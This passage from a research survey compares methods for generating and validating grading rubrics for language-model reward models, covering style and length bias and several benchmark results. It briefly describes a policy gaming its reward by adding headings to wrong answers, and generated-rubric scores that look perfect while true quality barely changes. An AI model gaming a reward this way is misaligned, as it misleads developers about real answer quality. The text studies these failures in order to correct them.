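The two sets of results conflict on AlpacaEval. In the first, length control lowers the score from 47.0 to 41.3, about level with the Skywork policy. Training raised the uncontrolled score by 13.5 points but the controlled score by only 5.1, so longer answers probably explain much of the apparent gain. In the second, the controlled score is almost 12 points higher than the uncontrolled one, which would suggest that the policy wins even though its answers are short. These results can't both describe the same policy, and until someone reproduces the experiment, AlpacaEval is weak evidence for either conclusion.

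### When style is part of quality

Some criteria about style are valid. If a user asks for a single sentence, an answer with five headings fails, however accurate it is. RubricBench's human annotators had a category for criteria about expression, and Zhang and colleagues accept criteria based on needs that the prompt only implies, such as plain words in an explanation for someone's grandparents.

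*EVALUESTEER* (2025) treats verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth as preferences that vary from person to person, and tests whether reward models can adapt to them. On this view, a judge that always prefers long answers, or always prefers short ones, is wrong for some users. Conventions also vary by academic field. In the human-written surveys that Guo and colleagues collected, physics surveys average 411 equations each, and computer science surveys have nearly three times as many tables as physics ones. A physicist may need an equation to follow the argument, even if it might look like a formatting choice to an outsider.

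So the aim can't be to remove every criterion about style. A developer needs to know whether this prompt, from this user, gives a reason for it. One way to find out would be to test each criterion about presentation in three steps:

1. Hide both answers and the label, so that nobody can justify the criterion by pointing to the winner.
2. Show a person or a model the prompt and the criterion, and ask which words in the prompt, or which known preference of the user, make it matter.
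3. Keep the criterion if the reason is specific, and drop it if the same reason would fit almost any prompt.

The third step is needed because "a clear structure helps the reader" can justify headings for any prompt. The step should apply only to criteria about presentation, because "is factually correct" also fits almost any prompt and should be kept.

It is harder to decide how strict the second step should be. Sun and colleagues instructed their baseline to reward style only where the prompt explicitly requires it. That rule is easy to apply, but taken literally it could exclude "avoids jargon" in the grandparents example, where the prompt doesn't mention vocabulary. Allowing implied needs fixes this but requires judgement again, because a model biased toward Markdown may find an implied need for it in most prompts. RubricBench used two annotators and a senior reviewer for each prompt,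 which is probably more reliable but expensive.

The poor results of the self-written rubrics on RM-Bench are weak evidence against this test. The model in that experiment had to invent its criteria as well as avoid rewarding polish, whereas a relevance test would filter criteria that a generator had already found by comparing answers. The test would still miss the indirect reward for length, because "mentions alcohol" is relevant to a question about painkillers however long the answer is.

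Under the test, the 68 °F rubric would lose the greeting and the offer of help, and would keep the list of steps only if the user asks how the conversion works.

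## Testing a criterion by editing the response

Editing a response tests a criterion more directly than asking which words in the prompt make the criterion matter, which relies on somebody's opinion. For example, if a greeting helps someone who wants to convert 68 °F to Celsius, adding one to a good answer should improve the answer. If it doesn't, the rubric shouldn't include the criterion, however many winning answers have a greeting.

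A controlled test of a criterion starts from one answer and tries to change a single thing in it. A preference pair can't provide this test, because its two answers usually differ in many ways. The invented near misses in Support Vector Rubrics and the adversarial answers in SibylSense help find missing criteria, but they can also differ from the better answer in several ways.

### Removal pairs and addition pairs

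Yang and colleagues built their method, Rubrics on Trial, around such edits. It doesn't use preference pairs. A model proposes criteria after reading the prompt, the current rubric, the results of earlier proposals and three reference answers that it wrote itself. In each round it either adds a criterion or splits one that bundles several requirements. Each new criterion then goes through a test:

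1. The model writes the best answer it can that passes the new criterion and everything already in the rubric.
2. It makes the smallest edit that causes this answer to fail the new criterion while still passing the rest. The original and the edited copy form a removal pair.
3. Starting afresh, it writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion but passes the rest. It may introduce an error only if no correct answer could fail the criterion.
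4. It makes the smallest edit that lets this answer pass. These two versions form an addition pair.
5. A comparator, which sees only the prompt and the two answers, judges each pair twice. The criterion stays only if, in both pairs, at least one verdict favours the version that passes it and no verdict goes the other way.

The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if the rubric hasn't changed for five.

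An example from the paper shows why the removal pair isn't enough. The prompt asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the rubric already requires 29. The proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps. The model writes an answer that factorises the other three numbers, explains why 29 is prime and selects it. The model then cuts this answer down to the letter of the correct option so that it fails the criterion. The comparator prefers the longer version because it justifies the choice, not because of the number of steps.

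In the addition pair, the starting answer fails the criterion but already justifies its choice by saying that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this reasoning into two steps adds nothing, so the comparator declares a tie and the criterion is discarded. Merging the two steps in the first answer would have been a gentler edit and might have produced a tie there too, but the model that makes the edits won't always find the gentlest one.

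Applied to the 68 °F criteria, the same test should produce ties for the greeting and the offer of help, so both would drop out. "Subtracts 32 before multiplying by 5/9" would pass on its removal pair, since the edited copy would probably give a wrong temperature. For the addition pair, though, the model could write a correct answer that adds 40, multiplies by 5/9 and subtracts 40, which also gives 20 °C. Rewriting that answer to subtract 32 first wouldn't improve it, so the criterion would fail. "States 20 °C" would pass, because an answer without that result doesn't answer the user's question.

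Those decisions are sensible for this one prompt, since a rubric shouldn't penalise a valid method. However, the test would delete the only criterion that also worked for 50 °F and keep one that didn't. It can remove unnecessary demands, including many about style, but it doesn't check whether a criterion works for other prompts.

### What the theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the rubric whose passing answers are better leads to a better policy. Let π be the policy before training and g(x, y) the true quality of answer y to prompt x. For a rubric r, define

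μ̂(r) = average of g(x, y) over answers from π that pass every criterion in r

and let μ(r) be the average quality of the policy's answers after training on r. The theorem states that μ(r) = μ̂(r), so comparing the passing answers of two rubrics is enough to rank the policies they would produce.

The proof assumes that π passes the rubric at least sometimes, and that the trained policy always passes it while staying as close to π as possible. Distance here means KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The closest such policy is π with the failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

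For a criterion c that the model adds to r, the predicted gain is

μ̂(r + c) − μ̂(r) = (1 − p) · Δ

where p is the share of answers passing r that also pass c, and Δ is how much better those answers are, on average, than the ones that pass r but fail c. Suppose 60% also pass c, and their average quality is 7, compared with 6 for the rest. The average then rises from 6.6 to 7, a gain of 0.4. A second theorem allows a policy that passes the rubric only with some minimum probability. It needs two more conditions: the new rubric must be no easier to pass than the old one, and answers that pass the old one must be at least as good as π's average answer.

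The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the policy stays close to π. Suppose π's answers with headings are correct more often than its answers without them. Then Δ is positive for the criterion "uses headings", and the theorem implies that adding it will help, because training removes the answers without headings and many errors with them. But a real policy can move away from π by learning to put headings on its wrong answers.

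Edited pairs guard against this better than the theorem suggests, because the two versions would be meant to differ only in their headings. But the theorem doesn't establish that the edits work. It is linked to the actual comparisons only if the passing and failing answers look like ordinary samples from π, and an answer edited to change only its headings may not.

### Planted criteria and trained policies

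To test the comparisons directly, Yang and colleagues took 200 reference rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had Gemini-3.1-Pro add one plausible but harmful criterion to a copy of each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then picked the better rubric in each pair, either by reading the two rubrics or by comparing answers written to follow each one. The figures are the share of pairs it judged correctly, with half credit for ties. ResearchQA is a collection of scholarly questions.

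| Benchmark | Comparing rubric texts | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| HealthBench | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| ResearchQA | 0.38 | 0.73 |

When the model read only the rubrics, it scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing on HealthBench and ResearchQA. It chose the harmful version more often than the original, perhaps because the extra criterion made the rubric look more careful. Comparing answers corrected most of these mistakes. However, this test is probably easier than detecting a criterion that is merely useless, like the greeting, because a harmful criterion should visibly damage an answer.

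Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured how often GPT-4.1-mini ranked benchmark answers correctly using the resulting rubrics. The average covers nine test sets, and the last column gives results on the chat section of RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness independently.

| Version | Average (%) | RM-Bench chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written in one step | 71.1 | 63.0 |
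| Repeated revision, comparing rubric texts | 74.3 | 63.1 |
| Repeated revision, removal pairs only | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| Repeated revision, addition pairs only | 77.3 | 65.0 |
| Repeated revision, both pairs | 79.2 | 68.0 |

Used alone, addition pairs did slightly better than removal pairs, which fits the prime-number example. On RM-Bench chat, removal pairs alone added less than a point to the one-step rubric's score, while both kinds together added five. The chat section is small, so these differences come from only a few prompts, but the earlier style test on RM-Bench points in the same direction. In its harder conditions, accuracy fell most in chat and safety, and the full method held up better than both the one-step rubric and the version without addition pairs.

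The gains depend on what the comparator can verify. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons with objectively correct labels, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 89.6% on reasoning questions, but rose only from 67.1% to 68.5% on coding. Yang and colleagues say the comparator may misjudge complex code and suggest running the code as a further check.

They then trained three small open models on about 2,000 real user prompts, with a fixed rubric for each prompt. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with four other ways of writing rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 27.8% to 47.1%, or from 29.1% to 38.5% after correction for length. One-step rubrics reached 35.5%, or 31.9% after correction. The length correction removes roughly half of the gain, but the advantage over one-step rubrics remains. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the three best methods all had corrected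 win rates between 43.7% and 44.0%.

On the hardest HealthBench conversations, most of the improvement came from fuller and better-presented answers. Across the three models, completeness scores rose by 3.3 to 5.4 points and communication scores by 2.8 to 4.7, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.4. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simpler checklist method raised accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for Rubrics on Trial. The small gains in accuracy may not be a fault of the criteria, since a rubric can't supply medical knowledge that a small model lacks.

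### Whether gains on one rubric carry over to another

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used edits to test whole rubrics. They checked whether an answer that gets better or worse under a generated rubric changes in the same direction under an expert one.

The experiment used 105 conversations from HealthBench, each with its physician-written rubric. Three models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5) wrote their own rubrics. They received only the conversation, without answers or preference labels, so the results apply to rubrics written from the prompt alone. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each conversation and edited its answer to either pass or fail every criterion in one of the rubrics. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the edited answer on the other rubric.

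The third column of the table shows the share of criteria on that other rubric that changed in the same direction, out of those that could have changed. The last two columns give the average number of words the edit inserted or deleted and the average length of the new answer relative to the old one.

| Edit | Scored on | Criteria that changed too | Words changed | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
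| Fail the expert rubric | Generated | 40–65% lost | 277 | 62% |
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert | 55–70% lost | 339 | 42% |
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert | 11% gained with Opus-5, no significant gain with the others | 78 | 146% |
| Pass the expert rubric | Generated | Significant gain only with Qwen3.8-27B | 118 | 123% |

Edits that make an answer worse on generated criteria often make it worse on expert criteria too, but edits that improve it on generated criteria rarely improve it on expert ones. Part of the difference must come from the size of the edits, since an answer that loses half its text will fail many criteria on almost any medical rubric. Skalnes and colleagues also edited for one criterion at a time, which kept answers at 92% of their original length or more. When GPT-5.6-Terra made an answer pass a generated criterion it had previously failed, at least one expert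 criterion improved in 13% to 18% of cases. When it made an answer fail a generated criterion it had previously passed, at least one expert criterion got worse in 43% to 53% of cases. The difference therefore remains with much smaller edits, although the damaging edits still changed about twice as many words as the improving ones.

Scores from the two rubrics can correlate closely across a mixed collection of answers despite this problem, because strong answers tend to do well on both and weak answers badly on both. That agreement may not hold during training, which pushes one policy towards passing whatever the rubric currently marks as failed.

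Of the edits in the table, the one that makes an answer pass the generated rubric is closest to training. A developer who watched only the generated rubric's score would see a perfect result, even though at best about one in nine of the failed expert criteria improved. The same rubrics look more useful for monitoring whether a change to a system has made its answers worse. Opus-5 wrote the most useful rubrics for improving answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the most sensitive ones for detecting damage.

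Skalnes and colleagues didn't train a policy, so these edits are only a proxy for training. Generated rubrics look somewhat better in actual training. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained on rubrics written from the prompt alone came fairly close to one trained on human-written rubrics. One possible reason is that their 7-billion-parameter policy still failed many basic criteria that both kinds of rubric include, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra already passes most of them. The similarity scores offer some support for this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 9, the generated criteria that GPT-5.6-Terra already passed scored about 4.5 for similarity to their closest expert criterion, and those it failed scored about 3.5. But the asymmetry also appeared with most of the other models whose answers Skalnes and colleagues tested, which is evidence against it.

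If prompt-only rubrics are weakest on criteria that the current answer fails, a preference pair might help with those criteria, since the chosen answer can show what the rejected one lacks. The same experiment could test this by editing answers to pass a pair-derived rubric and measuring how much the expert score rises.

### Training a reward model on edited answers

Edits can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents Crome, a method in which a language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of answers to a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The researchers call this list a causal rubric. The model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rubric only determines which edits go into the training data, and no judge applies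 it to answers later.

To discourage the reward model from using style, Crome adds pairs that should end in a tie. The main version of Crome makes these pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question, rather than by restyling an answer without changing its content. For instance, if the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, the two 68 °F answers are both useless, and neither the greeting nor the list of steps should make one score higher.

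For a pair with a better and a worse answer, the training penalty has the same form as in the shared bank of Sun and colleagues, log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the better answer's lead in reward. For a tied pair, d is the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty is

½ · [log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d)]

which is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

The researchers trained Crome models on UltraFeedback and compared them with ordinary reward models and RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust. Among models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare answers in pairs, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for the ordinary version, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. On the difficult chat comparisons, Crome beat RRM in three of six configurations and lost in the other three.

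A better test of resistance to style is reWordBench, which applies changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome seems to be more accurate than RRM in general and only slightly less sensitive to rewording.

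The researchers also tried editing style directly. In one variant, a model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the pair counted as a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the unrelated-question version did best on RewardBench. Every version with tied pairs beat the version without them. The researchers still regard restyled answers as unreliable, because changing either style or content can alter the other.

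That concern applies to their own theory. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the reward model's error depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and only logarithmically on the number of irrelevant features. One assumption is that content doesn't influence irrelevant features. But adding a warning about alcohol to an answer about a painkiller makes the answer longer, so length and content are hard to separate even in this simple case.

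### What else an edit changes

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much unintended changes can distort a result. The researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant if it had begun with a vowel, and vice versa, without changing anything else, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

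Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and its reward stayed at −5.6. The difference in reward between the two rewrites is zero, which is the right result, because the typos are fixed in both. This method works if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the feature under test. When they applied it to leading reward models of the time, the effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

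Rubrics on Trial partly guards against effects of the editing itself, because the edited answer fails the criterion in a removal pair and passes it in an addition pair. If editing always polishes an answer, the polish counts against the criterion in the removal pair, and if editing always damages an answer, the damage counts against it in the addition pair. A useless criterion therefore shouldn't win both pairs just because one answer in each was edited.

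The protection fails when the passing version has the same side effect in both pairs. Most criteria require something to be present, so the passing version is usually longer in both. Skalnes and colleagues found this pattern even with single-criterion edits, where answers grew by 6% to 15% when edited to pass and shrank by 8% when edited to fail. A comparator biased toward length would therefore tend to approve the criterion twice. Yang and colleagues instructed their comparator not to treat length, detail and formatting as benefits by themselves, but they didn't measure how well it followed that instruction. In their main experiments, the same model also proposed the criteria and wrote the answers, so a bias toward headings could affect every stage.

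A related problem in experiments that edit prompts is that models often change their output after any edit at all. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on a medical dataset remained significant. A third pair could provide a similar baseline for rubrics. It would compare the answer that fails the criterion with the same answer plus an unrelated sentence, as long as the one added in the addition pair. If the comparator favors the version with the unrelated sentence just as strongly, the win in the addition pair is weak evidence about the criterion.

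Testing criteria this way takes more computation than asking a model for a rubric. Each new criterion in Rubrics on Trial takes at least nine model calls: one for the proposal, two for the original answers, two for the edits and four for the comparisons. That excludes checks on whether the edits worked. Ten rounds take at least 90 calls for a single prompt, or 180,000 for the 2,000 training prompts if none stops early. The number of calls also keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. Yang and colleagues suggest training a generator to imitate the finished rubrics, which would spread the computation over future prompts.

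A shared bank of criteria could also spread out the computation. Testing each of the 1,024 criteria in the bank of Sun and colleagues on 20 relevant prompts would take about 164,000 calls, since the criteria have already been proposed. That is close to the number of calls for the 2,000 prompts, but developers would make them only once. The 20 prompts would also show whether a criterion helps beyond the comparison that first suggested it.

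## Writing criteria without a pair, and how the approaches compare

Another way to keep a rubric from overfitting to one comparison is to derive its criteria from what the task requires. If someone asks for 68 °F in Celsius, a person can write the criterion that the answer must be 20 °C before seeing any responses. Criteria drawn from a pair can also miss a requirement that neither response meets, such as a warning about alcohol when both responses are about a painkiller and neither includes one.

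Models given only the prompt write much worse criteria than people do, so researchers have looked for other information that they can give the model and that doesn't depend on which of two answers somebody preferred.

### Fixing the requirements before anyone answers

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) turns this idea into a rule. To write the initial rubric, the model receives the prompt, a reference answer and any annotations, and it may not use candidate answers to define requirements. Each criterion must describe something a judge can observe and name the facts that support it. Under this rule, the greeting could become a criterion in the 68 °F rubric only if the reference answer also had one.

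Later in training, the model that revises the rubric sees the policy's answers, but it may only clarify the wording. Fan and Yoon worry that a rubric rewritten around those answers would drift towards what the policy already does. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. An answer like this exposes loose wording such as "considers the patient's location", which a revision can tighten to "asks for the patient's location".

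A revision is accepted only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers, and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. GPT-5.4-mini fills all these roles in the published set-up, so the checks aren't very independent. Still, the same approach could work for preference pairs, with the task setting the requirement and the rejected answer only helping to word it. The task would require the right temperature, and the rejected answer would show that "converts correctly" should mention subtracting 32.

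Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with yes, no or maybe answers. It added 2.5 to 3.2 points on the accuracy measure for HealthBench's hardest conversations. But these experiments don't test the rule about candidate answers. The PubMedQA rubrics come from a template with six criteria, and the HealthBench rubrics come from physicians. Only the dental X-ray data started from model-written rubrics. The ablations remove the revisions, the weight changes or the evidence checks, but none removes that rule. Each configuration ran only once.

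A rubric revised to follow one policy's mistakes may be less useful for training a new one. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final, revised HealthBench rubric. It scored 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 from ordinary training with the original rubric. The full method, which revised the rubric during training, reached 13.02. Fan and Yoon suggest that requirements emphasised late in training may be less useful at the start. Wording fitted to one policy's answers may also transfer badly to another policy, just as criteria from one pair may transfer badly to other answers. With one run each, chance could explain some of these differences.

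### Comments that explain what mattered

Teachers and editors often write their reasons next to the passage they are commenting on. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) learn criteria from such inline comments. In the temperature example, an expert would mark "37.8 °C", write that 32 was not subtracted, and probably leave the greeting alone. A preference for the other answer alone doesn't identify which part was wrong or why.

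Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads experts' comments on a set of documents and writes an initial rubric. Each criterion includes the conditions under which it applies, the concern to raise and a few examples.
2. A second model receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric. It predicts the expert's comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment in substance and level of detail.
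4. Another model revises the rubric. When a prediction has failed, it can see which criteria led to the failure, and it may narrow them, split them or add a missing one.

After ten rounds, the researchers keep the rubric that predicts best on a separate set of documents and test it on a third set. This measures transfer directly, because the criteria must account for comments on documents that weren't used to write or choose them.

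Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain came from the seven tasks with synthetic comments, which a model had written from an existing rubric. Recovering a rubric from such comments is presumably easier than working out what a real reviewer cares about. On the two tasks with real comments, the score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. The gain for research proposals is smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric.

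The refined rubric for research proposals includes a criterion against informal, storytelling or marketing language. This criterion is about style, but a reviewer explicitly objected to the language, so nobody has to infer the reason from which answer won. It may still reflect personal taste, because one reviewer wrote all the proposal comments. Yoshida and colleagues compared their rubrics with having no rubric and with retrieving similar past comments, but not with rubrics written from preference pairs. The advantage of comments over pairs is therefore plausible but not directly tested.

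### Several answers from a strong and a weak model

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, replace the preference label with an assumption that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one. For each prompt, they collect five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model. GPT-5.1 then writes five draft rubrics from the prompt, the strong answers and any expert material in the dataset. A judge, GPT-5 mini, checks every answer three times against every criterion. For a criterion c, the researchers calculate what they call the strong–weak edge:

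e(c) = average pass rate of the strong answers − average pass rate of the weak answers

They keep the draft with the highest average edge and then look for gaps in it. They draw new criteria from the other drafts, from parts of the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover, and from faults that a reviewer model finds in deliberately bad answers and in answers written to satisfy the whole rubric. After that, they delete every criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that, according to a model, a weak or evasive answer could pass. The main results use two rounds of adding and deleting.

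Suppose all five strong answers to the 68 °F question subtract 32, but only one of the three weak ones does. The edge is then 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If all five strong answers also open with a greeting and only one weak answer does, the greeting has the same edge. Using several answers removes the quirks of any one of them, but all five strong answers share the habits of the model that wrote them. In a preference dataset with many models, a given model's style will sometimes appear in the rejected answers, but in this experiment GPT-5.1 wrote the strong answers for every prompt.

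The threshold of −0.10 can also keep useless criteria, since one that every answer passes has an edge of 0 and stays in the rubric unless the model flags it. The same threshold can remove a sound criterion. If the weak answers always pass, two failures among the fifteen verdicts on the strong answers bring the edge down to −0.13. For example, if a user asked for a brief reply and GPT-5.1 ran long, the criterion about brevity would be removed because the stronger model failed it.

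One published case shows both the value and the limits of this pruning. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. One added criterion required the answer not to say with absolute certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It penalised an answer that said so plainly, and the additions together ranked that answer below a more tentative one that the physicians' rubric had scored lower. Pruning removed this criterion and six others. Across eight test answers, the rank correlation with the physicians' scores fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after the additions and rose to 0.93 after pruning. But the final rubric still rewarded a calm, supportive tone and steps organised in a format such as a numbered list. Both may well help in an emergency, though a gap in pass rates between two models can't establish that.

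Tkachenko and colleagues also tried something close to writing criteria from a single pair. A model compared an answer with an expert's answer, listed the flaws in the first, and turned them into criteria. They report that these criteria tended to overfit by requiring the expert's particular details and choices. They give no figures, but critics of single pairs predict this failure, and it happened even with a correct answer from an expert. Methods that start from a reference answer, such as MetaRubric, face the same risk. The Rubricon instructions tell the generator that other good answers should pass too, which is meant to reduce this risk.

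### Rubricon against OpenRubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues measured agreement with experts on ProfBench and PRBench, which contain professional tasks, and on ACE, which contains everyday consumer tasks. For each prompt, they took eight fresh answers, several of them from models newer than GPT-5.1. They ranked the answers by the generated rubric and again by an expert's rubric, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. For RubricBench, they measured agreement with human preference labels.

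The table includes the generator that Lv and colleagues trained on experts' preferences between research reports, with and without extra material. The strong–weak edge comes from RRD, an earlier method that repeatedly breaks broad criteria into finer ones.

| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5 |
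| Lv and colleagues, prompt only | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 52.9 |
| Lv and colleagues, extra material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 52.4 |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7 |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 59.8 |

Rubricon's average correlation is 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the best alternative. This is the 9% improvement that Tkachenko and colleagues claim. About half of the difference comes from ACE, which has only 80 tasks. A correlation of about 0.4 also means the generated and expert rubrics often rank the answers differently.

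The gap between Rubricon and OpenRubrics is much larger, but several differences besides the source of the criteria could explain it. OpenRubrics used its small trained generator with only the prompt, while Rubricon used GPT-5.1 with sample answers. Rubricon also had an expert's reasoning on PRBench and an expert-written answer on HealthBench, the two sets where OpenRubrics did worst. When Lv and colleagues' generator received the same extra material, its correlation rose from 0.226 to 0.353 on PRBench and from 0.172 to 0.279 on HealthBench, without further training.

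Rubric length probably matters too. On HealthBench, OpenRubrics produced about 8 criteria per prompt and Rubricon about 23. A short rubric gives more answers the same score, which makes it harder to reproduce an expert's ranking. Simply pooling the criteria from all five Rubricon drafts raised the average correlation from 0.364 to 0.402.

The test may also have put OpenRubrics at a disadvantage, because the judge received one criterion and one answer but not the prompt. This setup suits the self-contained criteria that Rubricon calls for. OpenRubrics produces broad principles, such as avoiding unnecessary elaboration, which are hard to check without knowing what the user requested.

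The two methods differ by only 2.3 points on RubricBench, and each figure has a standard error of nearly 2. The figures also cover different pairs, because Tkachenko and colleagues counted a comparison only if the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.10. This was the case for 62% of comparisons with OpenRubrics and 51% with Rubricon. Preference labels therefore give no good reason to rank either method above the other.

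Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a policy, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others using the physicians' criteria. It scored 0.739 after training with Rubricon rubrics and 0.708 after training with RRD rubrics, a relative difference of 4.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the absolute difference is 0.021 to 0.043, and two other judges also scored the Rubricon policy higher. Training with RRD rubrics improved on the untrained policy by about three-quarters as much as training with Rubricon rubrics did. The experiment didn't include a policy trained with OpenRubrics or any other rubrics derived from preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether such rubrics make worse rewards.

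### What a hundred examples can show

Zhou and Tan ran a closer comparison when they validated their AutoChecklist software. They took 100 preference pairs from RewardBench and had GPT-5-mini write two checklists for each prompt, one from the prompt alone and one by a contrastive method. GPT-5 then scored both answers with each checklist. With the prompt-only checklist, the chosen answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10. With the contrastive one, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. The rest were ties.

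The five-pair difference is too small to support a ranking. Both checklists dealt with the same 100 pairs, so only the pairs on which one succeeded and the other didn't are informative. In the case most favourable to the prompt-only method, it won every pair that the contrastive method won, plus five more. If the two methods were equally good, five disagreements would all go the same way, in one direction or the other, with probability

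2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is still above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and any additional disagreements would weaken the evidence. If the methods disagreed on a quarter of all pairs, for example, it would take about 400 pairs for a five-point difference to reach two standard errors.

The software made the contrastive checklists in this test by generating its own candidate answers of varying quality and contrasting them, so these checklists didn't come from the labelled pairs either. The result therefore can't show how much a human preference label would have helped.

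In a second test, Zhou and Tan applied four kinds of checklist to authors' rebuttals to peer reviewers, using 100 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from a 2019 machine-learning conference. They used AUC to measure how well the share of criteria a rebuttal passed predicted whether the reviewer changed the rating. AUC is the probability that a rebuttal followed by a rating change scored higher than one that wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

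| Source of the checklist | AUC |
|---|---|
| Contrast between candidate rebuttals | 0.531 |
| The review alone | 0.587 |
| 1,000 reviewer sentences about weaknesses | 0.630 |
| Predefined dimensions of a good rebuttal | 0.668 |

The contrastive checklist did worst and was barely better than chance. But with 100 rebuttals, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.06 or more, depending on how many ratings changed. The gap between the contrastive checklist and the one written from the review alone is smaller than that standard error. The gap between the contrastive checklist and the best one is stronger evidence of a difference, but still uncertain. The order also depends on the outcome measured, since the contrastive checklist correlated better with the reviewer's rating (0.219) than the one from reviewer sentences did (0.192). Both samples support the claim that checklists carry some information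 about human judgements, but neither supports a ranking of prompt-only and contrastive methods.

### Rubrics from a pair and generators trained on them

These comparisons also mix up two questions: whether a rubric written from a particular pair works on other answers, and whether a model trained on thousands of such rubrics writes good ones for new prompts. In OpenRubrics, the rubrics written from pairs could work badly on other answers, but the trained model could still write good ones if training averages out the quirks of individual pairs. It's also possible that the pairs yield good criteria that a small model can't learn to predict from the prompt.

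Rubricon's comparison with OpenRubrics addresses only the second question. The low correlations on PRBench and HealthBench therefore don't show that the rubrics in the OpenRubrics training data were poor. The abandoned step with expert answers comes closer to addressing the first question, but no figures are given for it.

Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison with trained generators, including the one from OpenRubrics, when they tested Rubrics on Trial. Every method wrote its rubric from the prompt without seeing the benchmark answers, the same judge applied all the rubrics, and all criteria had equal weight. This removes the differences in inputs and judges that complicate the Rubricon table, but the models that write the rubrics still differ. The prompt-only methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the trained generators are dedicated models.

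### Three yardsticks

Even a perfectly matched comparison would leave a dispute about what to measure, as the Rubricon table suggests. Without extra material, Lv and colleagues' generator agrees with expert rubrics better than OpenRubrics does, with an average correlation of 0.246 against 0.167, but OpenRubrics is ahead by 4.6 points on preference labels. The two measures also use different prompts, so the reversal may partly reflect the tasks. Still, a developer could easily choose a different method depending on which measure they looked at.

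Agreement with preference labels is the most common measure, and it reflects any bias in the labels. Suppose that in 100 test pairs the labellers picked the more accurate answer 80 times and a less accurate but better formatted one 20 times. A rubric that always picks the more accurate answer agrees with 80% of the labels. A rubric that gets ten of those 80 pairs wrong but picks the better formatted answer in the other 20 agrees with 90%, although it is worse at finding accurate answers. Methods that learn from biased pairs have an advantage on test pairs with the same bias. The consistency filter in *CDRRM*, for example, already selects for agreement with preference labels, which is what such a test measures. RubricBench reduces this problem by including many pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

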